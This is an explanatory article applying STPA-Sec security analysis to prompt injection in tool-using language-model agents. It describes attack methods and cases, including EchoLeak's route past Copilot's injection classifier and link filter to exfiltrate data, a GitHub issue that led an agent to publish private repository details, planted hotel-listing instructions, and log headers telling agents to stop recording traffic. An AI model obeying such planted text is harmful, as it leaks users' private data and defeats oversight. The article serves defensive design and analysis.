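# Prompt injection and poisoned tool outputs in language-model agents, analysed with STPA-Sec

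## Systems-theoretic security analysis and the tool-using agent

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model use software tools to search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or send messages for its user. These tasks require the model to read text that strangers wrote. Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in such text, such as a web page or an email, so that the model carries them out as though its user had asked. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and gave the first systematic account of it; earlier work had assumed the attacker was the person typing. "Poisoned tool output" is a slightly wider term that covers any text or data an adversary wrote or altered before a tool returned it to the model, whether it contains instructions or is merely false.

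System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, where analysts use it to work out how an aircraft or a car could harm people even if every part works. STPA-Sec extends the analysis to harm that an adversary causes on purpose. The method treats an accident as a loss of control, and one of its standard cases is a controller that sends the wrong command because it receives wrong information. An agent that reads a poisoned email is in much the same position, which is why it makes sense to try the method on agents. Few published analyses have done so yet.

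### The four steps of STPA

Older hazard analyses look for parts that break. The analyst lists the components, estimates how often each one fails and combines the estimates into a figure for the whole system. Leveson and Thomas (2018) object in their STPA handbook for practitioners that many modern accidents involve no broken part. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines the moment the legs touched the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced false touchdown signals. This was normal for those sensors, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The software cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface, although both it and the sensors had worked as designed.

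STPA therefore models a system as a set of control loops. Its four steps are easiest to follow in an invented example, in which an automatic controller opens a gas tank's relief valve when a gauge shows high pressure.

The analyst begins by naming losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome the stakeholders refuse to accept, such as a death, a large bill or a leaked record. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. For the tank, the loss is injury to people nearby, and the two hazards are pressure above what the wall can bear and gas escaping where people are standing. A broken gauge is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes the analyst overlook others. They advise limiting the list of hazards to about seven to ten. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, for example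 that tank pressure must stay below the limit.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they send downwards (control actions) and the feedback they receive from below. Controllers with more authority appear higher in the diagram. Each controller has a control algorithm, which it uses to choose commands, and a process model, its internal representation of the thing it controls. The valve controller's algorithm is to open the valve above ten bar, and its process model is the latest pressure reading. An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists, not that commands are obeyed or that feedback is accurate.

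The third step goes through the control actions one by one and asks when each would be unsafe. An unsafe control action (UCA) is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. It can take four forms:

1. The controller does not give a command that safety requires. The valve stays shut while the pressure is above the limit.
2. The controller gives a command that creates a hazard. The valve opens while a maintenance crew is working at the vent.
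3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The valve opens ten minutes after the pressure passed the limit.
4. The command stops too soon or goes on too long. The valve closes again with the pressure still high. This form applies only to commands that have a duration.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. A controller either gives a command or withholds it, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. The proof covers only the types, so an analyst can still miss a context in which a command is dangerous. Opening a valve, for example, may be safe or unsafe depending on the pressure and who is at the vent. The context must state the real condition ("while the pressure is above the limit") and not what the controller believes it to be, because mistaken beliefs are causes and belong to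 the fourth step. An unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the method assumes a worst case in which the safeguard also fails.

The fourth step looks for loss scenarios, which are causal accounts of how an unsafe control action comes about, or of why a safe one has no effect. Leveson and Thomas group them by their place in the loop:

- **Controller behaviour.** The controller itself breaks, its algorithm is flawed, another controller sends it an unsafe command, or its process model does not match reality.
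- **Feedback.** Information arrives late, arrives wrong or never arrives, or the designers never provided for it.
- **Control path.** The controller sends the right command, and something between the controller and the process loses it, delays it or garbles it.
- **Controlled process.** The command arrives and the process fails to respond as it should, perhaps because of some outside disturbance or a conflicting command.

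Factors from these groups can combine to cause an accident. If the gauge sticks at four bar while the real pressure climbs to twelve, the controller's process model stays at four bar, its algorithm correctly keeps the valve shut, and the tank bursts. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to write out the whole chain, because a list of factors such as "gauge failure" does not show how they combine.

This analysis takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could yield 80 unsafe control actions (four types for each control action) and 320 loss scenarios (four for each unsafe control action). Leveson and Thomas report that, in the comparisons they know of, STPA cost far less than older techniques and found every causal scenario those techniques found, plus others.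 But Leveson originated the method, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which is sympathetic to STPA, still counts it among the labour-intensive methods.

### From accidents to attacks

William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA-Sec in 2013 and 2014. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) treats a threat as something that exploits a vulnerable state, and directs the analysis at the system structure that allowed that state to arise. The analyst therefore starts from the losses, as in a safety analysis, and considers the attacker late. Security analysis usually starts instead with who might attack, by what means and by which route.

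Starting the analysis from losses rather than attacks makes a practical difference for agents. A malicious email can be worded in endless ways, so an analyst who starts from attacks will always miss some. If the analysis starts from a loss, such as confidential mail reaching an outsider, the analyst asks which commands could cause it, and an agent with a fixed set of tools can issue only a limited number of kinds of command.

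Most of the procedure stays as it was. Leveson and Thomas say that the control structure and the search for unsafe control actions do not change at all when the concern is security. The extra work falls in the fourth step, where the analyst also asks whether an adversary could introduce a flaw in the control algorithm, and how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read the feedback and the commands. For the tank, with the valve shut and the pressure above the limit, the two sets of scenarios run in parallel:

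| Place in the loop | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Controller behaviour | A technician enters the wrong opening pressure | An intruder changes the opening pressure |
| Feedback | The gauge sticks at four bar | Someone sends the controller a false reading of four bar |
| Control path | A broken wire stops the "open" command | Someone blocks the "open" command |
| Controlled process | The valve opens, but ice has closed the vent pipe | The valve opens, but someone has plugged the vent pipe |

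Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, state the principle behind the table, which is that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, intent is the main difference between them, and a measure that removes the flaw may prevent both. An example from Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, supports the first part. A calendar agent resolves scheduling conflicts and emails the people affected. When a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, but an attacker could use the same flaw, an open route from private calendar entries to outgoing mail.

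On shared remedies, Walsh and colleagues write only that a fix "may" prevent both. The hedge is justified because an accident depends on conditions happening to line up, whereas an attacker can arrange them and try again after every failure. Doshi and colleagues make this point about the auxiliary models used to screen an agent's inputs and outputs, which raise the chance of catching an attack, although a persistent attacker may need to get through only once. A fix that makes a rare accident very rare can therefore be worth having for safety and still be nearly useless for security, while a fix that closes the route altogether serves both.

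Leveson (2020) later argued for a single definition covering safety and security, and concluded from it that security should look beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out. Agents illustrate why, because an attacker can send a poisoned email without breaking into any system, and the agent opens it as part of its normal operation.

### The agent as a control loop

An agent runs in a loop. Software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The context consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads the context and produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for the software to run a function with specific inputs, such as sending an email to a given address. The software runs the function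 and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the whole context again, and the loop repeats until the model answers without calling a tool.

According to Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. It emits a structured request, which the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out. Ordinary software therefore always sits between the request and its effect, and could in principle block the request. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools from different providers. MCP makes tools easy to add but, as Doshi and colleagues point out, makes it harder to foresee how they will interact, since the output of one tool can influence which tool the model picks next and what it sends there.

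Set beside the relief valve, the agent fits the STPA diagram fairly well:

| Part of the loop | Relief valve | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| Higher controller | Plant operator | User |
| Controller | Valve controller | Language model |
| Control algorithm | "Open above ten bar" | The model's trained behaviour, shaped by its standing instructions |
| Process model | The latest pressure reading | What the model infers about the situation from its context |
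| Control action | Open or close | Tool call |
| Control path | Wire and actuator | Software that runs the call |
| Feedback | Gauge reading | Tool output |
| Controlled process | Tank and gas | Mailbox, files, accounts and anything else the tools can change |

Walsh and colleagues draw a similar diagram for a swarm of surveillance drones. A human operator tells an agent what they want, the agent sends mission commands through a tool server, and position and status reports come back up. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a class of software that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. It lists the model as one controller among several, alongside the layer that validates the model's output, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call. That differs from the table above, which places the software around the model in the control path. Either choice is defensible,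 because software can be treated as a controller if it can refuse a call and as part of the path if it only passes the call along. Leveson and Thomas think that such choices seldom change the result much, because if the analyst labels a command as feedback and so misses a problem in the third step, the problem turns up in the fourth.

The valve and the agent differ in ways that three rows of the table do not show. One difference is in the control algorithm. An engineer can read and check the valve's rule, but a language model's behaviour comes from training data, so there is no written rule to inspect. An analyst can only constrain the commands the model outputs, or test the model without knowing whether the tests are representative.

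Bad feedback can also last longer in a tool-using agent than in a physical control system. A false pressure reading disappears as soon as a true one replaces it, but tool outputs accumulate in the agent's context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its coding agent, describes a prompt that grows with the conversation and an agent that might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Unless the software trims or summarises the context, a sentence from the third call is still in the prompt at the two-hundredth and, as Doshi and colleagues note, can influence all the reasoning that follows.

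The largest difference concerns authority. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the thermometer does not control the controller. By that test, an incoming email is feedback, whoever wrote it and whatever it contains, and its sender is not a controller. In the tank, the wiring enforces this distinction because the gauge line carries only numbers, which cannot be orders. In an agent, the user's request and the tool's output both reach the model as text in one context, and the model cannot reliably tell which one to obey.

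A poisoned tool output can therefore do damage in two ways, which an analysis has to distinguish. An invoice with an altered account number corrupts the process model, just as the false pressure reading did, and a second source, such as the supplier's earlier invoices, could reveal the change. An invoice with an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's last ten emails acts more like a command from another controller that is not in the diagram. Checking that instruction against earlier invoices would not help, because an instruction is neither true nor false.

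## How text returned by a tool can act as a command

A language model has trouble telling its user's orders from a stranger's because current models put both through the same computation.

### One sequence and one function

Let $s$ stand for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), $u$ for the user's request, $a_i$ for the model's $i$-th tool call and $o_i$ for the output that came back. The context at step $t$ joins all of these end to end:

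$$c_t = s \parallel u \parallel a_1 \parallel o_1 \parallel \dots \parallel a_{t-1} \parallel o_{t-1}$$

The model is a function $f$ that turns this sequence into probabilities for what comes next, and the next action is sampled from them: $a_t \sim f(c_t)$. Because $f$ takes the whole sequence as one input, the model has to infer from the text itself which parts are instructions. A bank's transfer function, by contrast, takes the amount and the account number as separate inputs.

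Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, follow such a string through a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The model splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, its vector. The word "send" gets the same vector whether the user typed it or a stranger did. At each layer after that, the position $p$ from which the model produces its output takes in a weighted sum of the vectors at all earlier positions $j$. If $T$ is the set of positions with trusted text and $U$ the set with untrusted text, the sum is

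$$h_p = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{pj} W h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{pj} W h_j$$

The weight $\alpha_{pj}$ sets how much position $j$ contributes, and the model computes it from the content of the text. The split into halves exists only in the analysis, because the model uses the same matrix $W$ in both and adds up all the positions without distinguishing them. A defender cannot set the untrusted weights to zero, since the model could then not read the email it has to summarise.

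Pant and colleagues go on to claim that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible inside such a model. Suppose an ideal observer looks at one internal vector and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally common, the observer's error rate is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce vectors with the same distribution and 1 when their vectors never coincide. A distance of 0.9 would leave an error of 5%. The raw token vectors from the two sources are certain to overlap somewhat, because the same word always gets the same vector. Pant and colleagues assume that the vectors also overlap in deeper layers, where context has already changed them. They add that training covers a finite number of phrasings while an attacker can choose from an unlimited number, so good behaviour in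 training cannot guarantee the same on a new phrasing.

This argument does not fully support its conclusion. A model without a guarantee may still behave correctly, and the last step of the proof moves from "cannot guarantee" to "fails" without showing a failure. In a small test by the same researchers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five injections, although the wording and length of their answers changed. The weaker claim is sound, and it is the one that matters for a worst-case method such as STPA: the computation contains no boundary, so any separation a model shows is learned.

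### Role markers

Software inserts a role marker before each part of the context, a special token which signals that the user's message or tool output follows. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes where these markers came from. Early language models only continued text, so one given the question "What is 1+1?" might reply "What is 2+2?". People got answers by writing the prompt as a script, with a line for the user and an empty line for the assistant. Model makers later replaced the script labels with special tokens, and they now train models to obey text after the user marker and to use text after the tool marker without obeying it.

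A role marker is therefore a learned convention. It enters $c_t$ as one more token, and its effect comes from training. Pant and colleagues point out that an attacker can forge a marker by typing it into a web page. Carefully written software can filter out forged markers, but the experiments of Ye and colleagues suggest that attackers do not need them.

Those experiments measured which role a piece of text has inside the model. Ye and colleagues wrapped the same neutral web passages in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the model's internal vectors. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that the markers leave. They then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations behind the tool marker. On four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifier still put 76–88% probability on "user" and never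 more than 20% on "tool", so text that sounds like a user leaves much the same trace as the user's marker.

The strength of the trace also predicted which attacks worked. Ye and colleagues hid the same command, to upload a file of secrets, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the text around the command, in 212 ways, such as adding a line that falsely labelled the next words as the user's.

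Ye and colleagues sorted 1,000 attempts into equal-sized groups by how strongly the command registered as user text. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. This is a correlation, and a line that makes a command look like the user's might also make it more persuasive in some other way. However, the command itself never changed, and the pattern held even among the versions that all claimed to come from the user.

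Imitating the model's own reasoning worked even better. Ye and colleagues gave an agent the same kind of task and planted a plain command in the page. Most of the models, which date from 2025, obeyed it in 0–2% of attempts, and one small model did in 26%. When the page also contained a forged passage in the style of the model's private reasoning, the agents obeyed in 56–70% of attempts. In a parallel test with harmful chat requests, rewording the forgery while keeping its argument cut success from 61% to 10%, so most of the effect came from the style.

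Training a model to respect roles can teach it a shortcut instead. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes a fine-tuned model that seemed to tell roles apart but relied on the type of task. It carried out a grammar check requested in the user's text, against its system instructions, because its training examples had included similar tasks as instructions to obey. Training examples designed to break the shortcut raised its score on one set of attacks from 33% to 96%. Changing the prompt layout is no more reliable. *BASIS* (2026) compared six prompt designs on six models and four tasks, and separating the roles often gave a lower robustness score than the plain prompt. Restating the task and adding an explicit safety rule helped most consistently.

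### Why the database remedy does not carry over

SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, and programmers found a remedy for it. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's orders by pasting the name from a form into a line of SQL, the language of database queries: `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '...'`. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's orders. A parameterised query prevents this. The website sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the name, so it only compares what the visitor typed with the stored names.

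In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting the remedy for SQL injection to work for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a database handles instructions and data in inherently different ways, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, the model may treat that line as part of its instructions.

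The difference comes from what each program has to do with the input. A database can handle a customer's name by comparing characters, without interpreting it. A model that summarises an email has to interpret the email, and it does so with the same computation that interprets the request. A placeholder that kept the email out of the command would also keep it out of the summary. Some systems keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions, but they enforce this separation in software outside that model.

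*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) defines the conditions for a real boundary between commands and data. A trusted part of the system must classify every input as command or data based on the channel it came through, never on its content. The system must be able to check the classification before it acts, and attackers must be unable to change it. Finally, no input classified as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands. Parameterised queries meet all the conditions. Role markers fail the last one even when software inserts them correctly, because nothing stops text that follows a tool marker from triggering a tool call.

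David C concludes that developers should think of a model as a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls the language model "inherently confusable" and advises them to limit the damage instead. He says there is a good chance that developers will never mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

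Other researchers leave the question more open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, lists provable separation of instructions and data, "if attainable", as a research problem. Pant and colleagues exempt some designs from their theorem, including models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders. The disagreement is therefore about future architectures. For today's models, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation that depends on the model. Like David C, it recommends enforcing limits outside the model.

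Processors once had a similar flaw, in that they would execute any bytes an attacker managed to write into memory. Marking each region of memory as writable or executable, but never both, stopped the simplest attacks. This was only a partial fix, because attackers turned to reusing code that was already there. Pant and colleagues estimate that a mature set of defences took about three decades to develop after the flaw was discovered.

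### Marking the source inside the model

Several groups have tried to build the mark that separates instructions from data into the model's internal vectors, where an attacker cannot type it. Earlier, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found no dedicated mechanism for this distinction in any of nine models and introduced a score for how well a model separates the two. The tester places an unrelated instruction once among the instructions and once in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only in the first case.

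Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vector of every data token by 90 degrees before it enters the first layer, so "send" in an email and "send" in a request no longer start out identical. The surrounding software decides which tokens are data, according to where they came from. Zverev and colleagues then fine-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. The separation score rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over comparison models that used markers and a prompt explaining them, mostly with little loss of ability. Attack success rates, the share of test attacks in which the model does what the attacker wanted, fell as well. The figures are averages over six models:

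| Test of indirect injection | Markers and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. In the last test the rate for Mistral 7B fell from 24.3% to 10.8%, while the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. To check that the rotation caused the gains, Zverev and colleagues gave the planted instructions unrotated vectors, and the model carried them out almost twice as often.

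Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a mark showing a text's privilege level loses its effect in later layers if it is applied only at the input, so they added a learned vector for that level at every layer. They tested this against attackers who use the model's weights to tune a string of text automatically. On models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, these attacks succeeded between 1.6 and 9.2 times less often than against earlier marking methods. In one of their two test sets, the planted instruction was always to print "hacked!", which is far simpler than carrying out a harmful series of tool calls.

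*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) reports the lowest attack success rates. In its defence, the application labels each token with its origin, and the model uses the label to suppress untrusted instructions. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the success rate of one automatic attack with access to the weights fell from 50.71% to 1.44%, and that of another fell from 47.81% to 0.87%. According to the paper, this is because rewording an attack cannot change the label.

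Even an unforgeable label of origin is not an enforced boundary, because the model has only learned how to respond to the label, and the learned response sometimes fails. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early instance of the separation their theorem calls for, yet planted instructions still worked 28% of the time on one test. The experiments used small models and single exchanges, and Zverev and colleagues left longer conversations to later work. In a long agent run, the model may copy a planted instruction into its own notes, and the label could then mark the model as the source.

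A low attack success rate can also mean that the model skips anything resembling an instruction. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) builds test cases that expose this. In one, the model has to list every university named in a text that contains the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the planted question answers "California", and one that ignores it leaves Stanford off the list. The correct response is to treat the question as data and include Stanford. Some tasks require the agent to act on instructions it finds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of learning to use a programming interface from a web page, so a rule never to follow instructions found in tool output would make agents less useful.

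### False data and injected goals

Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop an instruction planted in an invoice, but not an altered account number. Similarly, suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest hotel within walking distance of a conference. One hotel has entered a false address on the booking site, so the agent books a room 20 kilometres away. It is still pursuing the user's goal, but with a wrong process model. If another hotel's listing contains an instruction for any assistant reading it to email the traveller's passport scan to an outside address before booking, an agent that complies is pursuing a goal its user never had.

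An agent with goal $g$ and beliefs $b$ about the world chooses its action as a function $\pi(g, b)$. The false address changes $b$, and the passport instruction changes $g$. The valve controller's goal is in its control algorithm and its beliefs are in its process model, and the gauge can change only the beliefs. A language-model agent infers both from $c_t$, so one listing can corrupt either.

If the agent perfectly separated instructions from data, it would treat the passport instruction as data and not follow it. It would still use the false address, because an address is data and the user wanted the agent to rely on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also notes that hostile data can corrupt an agent through the arguments of its tool calls. As with the altered invoice, checking a second source, such as an independent map, could expose the error. Booking only rooms with free cancellation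 would limit the cost.

A tool output can steer an agent with a false fact as well as with an order. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) note in *Agents of Chaos*, a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, that an agent may treat untrusted content as an instruction, as evidence or as authority. For example, a listing could falsely state that a hotel accepts bookings only from guests who have emailed a passport scan. The statement contains no order, but an agent trying to book the room for the user may send the scan. Filters that look for commands would miss it, and so would a model that never obeys its tool outputs. Separating instructions from data can therefore fail to prevent the intended loss if the attacker can turn the order into a false fact.

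### Drawing the missing arrow

An ordinary control structure for the hotel agent contains the first four arrows below. The fifth has to be added.

| From | To | What it carries | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Model | The request | Command |
| Model | Booking site and email | Searches, bookings, messages | Command |
| Booking site | Model | Listings | Feedback |
| Hotel owner | Booking site | Listing text | Outside input |
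| Hotel owner | Model, through the listing | Planted instructions | Unintended command |

To find these arrows, the analyst asks who can write to the source of each feedback channel that carries free text. Each of those parties gets a command arrow along the feedback path into the model. A dashed line is useful for showing that the designers never gave the party any authority. A channel that carries only a number or a choice from a fixed list needs no dashed arrow, since its contents can be false but cannot act as a command. Truong-Le and colleagues observe that attackers may plant content long before it takes effect, so the analyst also has to include people who could write to the source in the past.

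STPA's usual diagram, with commands running down and feedback running up, arguably hides this arrow. In the third step, analysts examine the commands of the controllers in the diagram. A hotel owner is not among them, so analysts don't consider in that step what the owner might order, and a reader of the diagram would take the user to be the agent's only source of instructions.

The method can find the problem even if the owner is not in the diagram. The third step lists the model's own commands, and "the model emails a passport scan to an outsider" is unsafe whoever prompted it. The fourth step looks for the causes of each unsafe command, including feedback that an adversary has injected or altered, so it identifies the listing as a cause.

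This reply is right about coverage, but the ordinary diagram can still lead the analyst to the wrong remedy. An analyst who classes the listing as corrupted feedback will naturally look for ways to make the feedback accurate, such as the independent map. The map can correct the false address, but it doesn't stop the agent from following the passport instruction. The dashed arrow prompts the analyst to ask whether a hotel owner should have the authority to make the agent send documents at all.

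The model's fixed set of tools limits the damage that any text from the owner can do, as it did with the malicious email. David C advises developers to plan for the worst case, an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call.

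## The channels through which hostile text reaches an agent

The hotel owner in the earlier example could write to only one channel, but a working assistant reads from many. To draw the dashed arrows, an analyst has to know who can write to each channel. How long the text stays within the agent's reach also matters, because a planted instruction can take effect at any time until someone removes it.

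### Eight channels

| Channel | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | How long the text lasts | Commands it can influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, anyone who may post there, anyone who breaks in | When it searches the web or opens a link | In the context until the run ends; on the page until someone removes it | Every later call in the same run |
| Email and calendar entries | Anyone who knows the address | When the user asks about messages or plans, or a search finds the entry | In the mailbox until someone deletes it | Calls in every run that brings the entry up |
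| Documents and retrieved records | Colleagues, partners, customers who fill in forms | When search software picks them as relevant to a question | As long as the store keeps them | Calls in every run that brings them up |
| Tool responses | The tool's operator and anyone whose text the tool passes on | Straight after the call | In the context until the run ends | Every later call in the same run |
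| Screenshots | Anyone whose text or picture appears on the screen | Each time it looks at the screen | As long as the image stays in the context | Clicks, typing and any program the agent can open |
| Tool descriptions supplied through MCP | The operator of the MCP server | Before it chooses a tool | As long as the tool stays connected | Calls to every connected tool, not only the one described |
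| Stored memory | The agent, and so anyone whose text the agent may save | At the start of a conversation, or when a topic comes up | Until someone deletes the entry | Calls in all later conversations |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent, and so anyone who can write to it | When the other agent hands over work or results | In the context until the run ends, longer if either agent saves it | The receiving agent's calls, including ones the sender cannot make |

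The entries in the last column are broad because only the agent's tools limit what hostile text can do, as with the hotel listing. A poisoned web page can do little harm through an agent that only searches the web and holds no private data, but a great deal through one that also reads the user's files and sends email.

Web pages suit attackers who have no particular victim in mind. One poisoned page works on every user whose agent opens it, so reaching more victims takes no extra effort. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a study of 36 incidents and demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026. In two of the attacks it lists, the hostile text was in a web address, not on the page it led to.

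An attacker needs only a person's address to send them hostile text in an email or calendar invitation. Brodt and colleagues list a demonstration in which calendar invitations made Google Assistant operate smart-home devices and spy on the user through a video call. An invitation can also take effect months after it is sent, when the user first asks the agent about the week of the event.

The user usually doesn't choose which documents and records enter the context. Search software picks the passages that seem closest to the user's question, and the model reads them. Outsiders can often add text to the collection being searched. In a 2025 demonstration against Salesforce's agent platform, the hostile text arrived through a public enquiry form that fed a company's customer database. Schneider's talk for security engineers, *Every Component Passed Review*, cites a test in which five poisoned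 documents among millions steered a basic system's answers more than 90% of the time.

Tool responses can carry text from people who have never dealt with the agent or its user. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* reports a story from Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security company Check Point. A firm used agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. The logs included web request headers, some of which accept free text from the sender. Intruders used these headers to ask the agents not to record their traffic for a while, and the agents complied. Merveille did not name the firm, so others cannot check the account, but the mechanism is plausible because such logs include text from outsiders.

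Some agents operate a computer from screenshots, so any picture, advertisement or open window on the screen can contain instructions. Researchers showed in October 2023 that a model would follow text hidden in an image, and Brodt and colleagues mention text in a colour so close to the background that people do not notice it. A filter that inspects only text input will miss both.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software. They are in the context from the start, so a description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. In an example Schneider made up for his talk, the description of a dependency-checking tool includes a claim that an audit rule requires the contents of the project's secret settings. The model might then read the settings with a different tool and pass them along. Attacks on tools, MCP and agent actions make up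 the largest share of the 284 distinct attacks in the review by Truong-Le and colleagues.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history and adding what it finds to its context. Outsiders cannot question Copilot, but they can email employees, so their text can enter its context. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found an attack they called EchoLeak, in which a single email could make Copilot hand private data to an outsider without anyone clicking on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports but does not reproduce it.

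The email first had to get past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. The researchers worded the instructions as though they were meant for the employee, without mentioning an AI, and the classifier let the email through. Copilot's search then had to retrieve the email from the mailbox. The researchers wrote a long email that covered many workplace subjects, so that an ordinary question about any of them could retrieve it.

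Once the email was in the context, the model followed its instructions. It chose the most sensitive information available and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed some ways of writing a link. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, which meant sending the address to the site that hosted it. A browser rule allowed images only from an approved list of sites, but one service on that list, belonging to Microsoft Teams, would fetch any outside address passed to it. The request therefore went through Teams to the researchers' server with the data inside. The employee saw at most a broken image. The email had also asked Copilot not to cite it as a source.

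Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the attack had affected no customers.

Schneider uses EchoLeak to argue that a system can leak data even if each of its components would pass a security review on its own. The mail system accepted a properly delivered email, the search returned material the employee was entitled to see, and the browser loaded an image from an approved site. His argument fits those parts well, but it fits the classifier and the link filter less well, since both missed what they were there to catch. Reddy and Gujral count them as failures, along with the browser rule.

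Repairing any one of the three safeguards would have blocked this particular email, but the system would still have put an outsider's text and the company's secrets into one context. Ravia calls the underlying flaw an "LLM scope violation": text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is a form of the confused deputy problem. None of the safeguards tested for a scope violation. The classifier checked the wording of the email, the filter checked the form of the link, and the browser rule checked the immediate destination of the request.

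The control action is the hardest part for an STPA analyst to foresee. The loss, confidential records reaching an outsider, is easy to name. But Copilot had no command for sending anything outside the company, and Reddy and Gujral note that it could not send emails on its own. It wrote an answer on the employee's screen, which a diagram would show as information going back to the user. The browser then turned part of that answer into a request to the outside world, so Copilot could send data out by writing an answer. A correct entry in the list of unsafe control actions would be "Copilot puts private data into an answer that the display software will turn into an outside request". The analyst can write this entry only if the diagram includes the display software.

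An approved list of destinations can also go out of date. The Salesforce demonstration showed that an attacker could spend five dollars to buy an expired web domain that was still on the platform's approved list.

### The GitHub issue

GitHub is a website where programmers store code. Anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an "issue", a post with a title and a description. Programmers can connect an agent to the site through GitHub's MCP server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an issue could make such an agent act against its user's interests.

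The security company's researchers set up an account with several private projects and one public project, a Pacman game. They posted an issue with planted instructions on the public project. Then, acting as the user, they asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the project's open issues. The agent read the issue, opened the private projects and published what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) on the public project, where anyone could read it. The pull request contained information about the private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

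The demonstrated attack did not involve a compromised tool, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* stresses that it used no bug in the server. The agent could read the private projects because the server acts with the user's own account. Invariant Labs conclude that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching the server, because the flaw lies in the design of the agent system as a whole.

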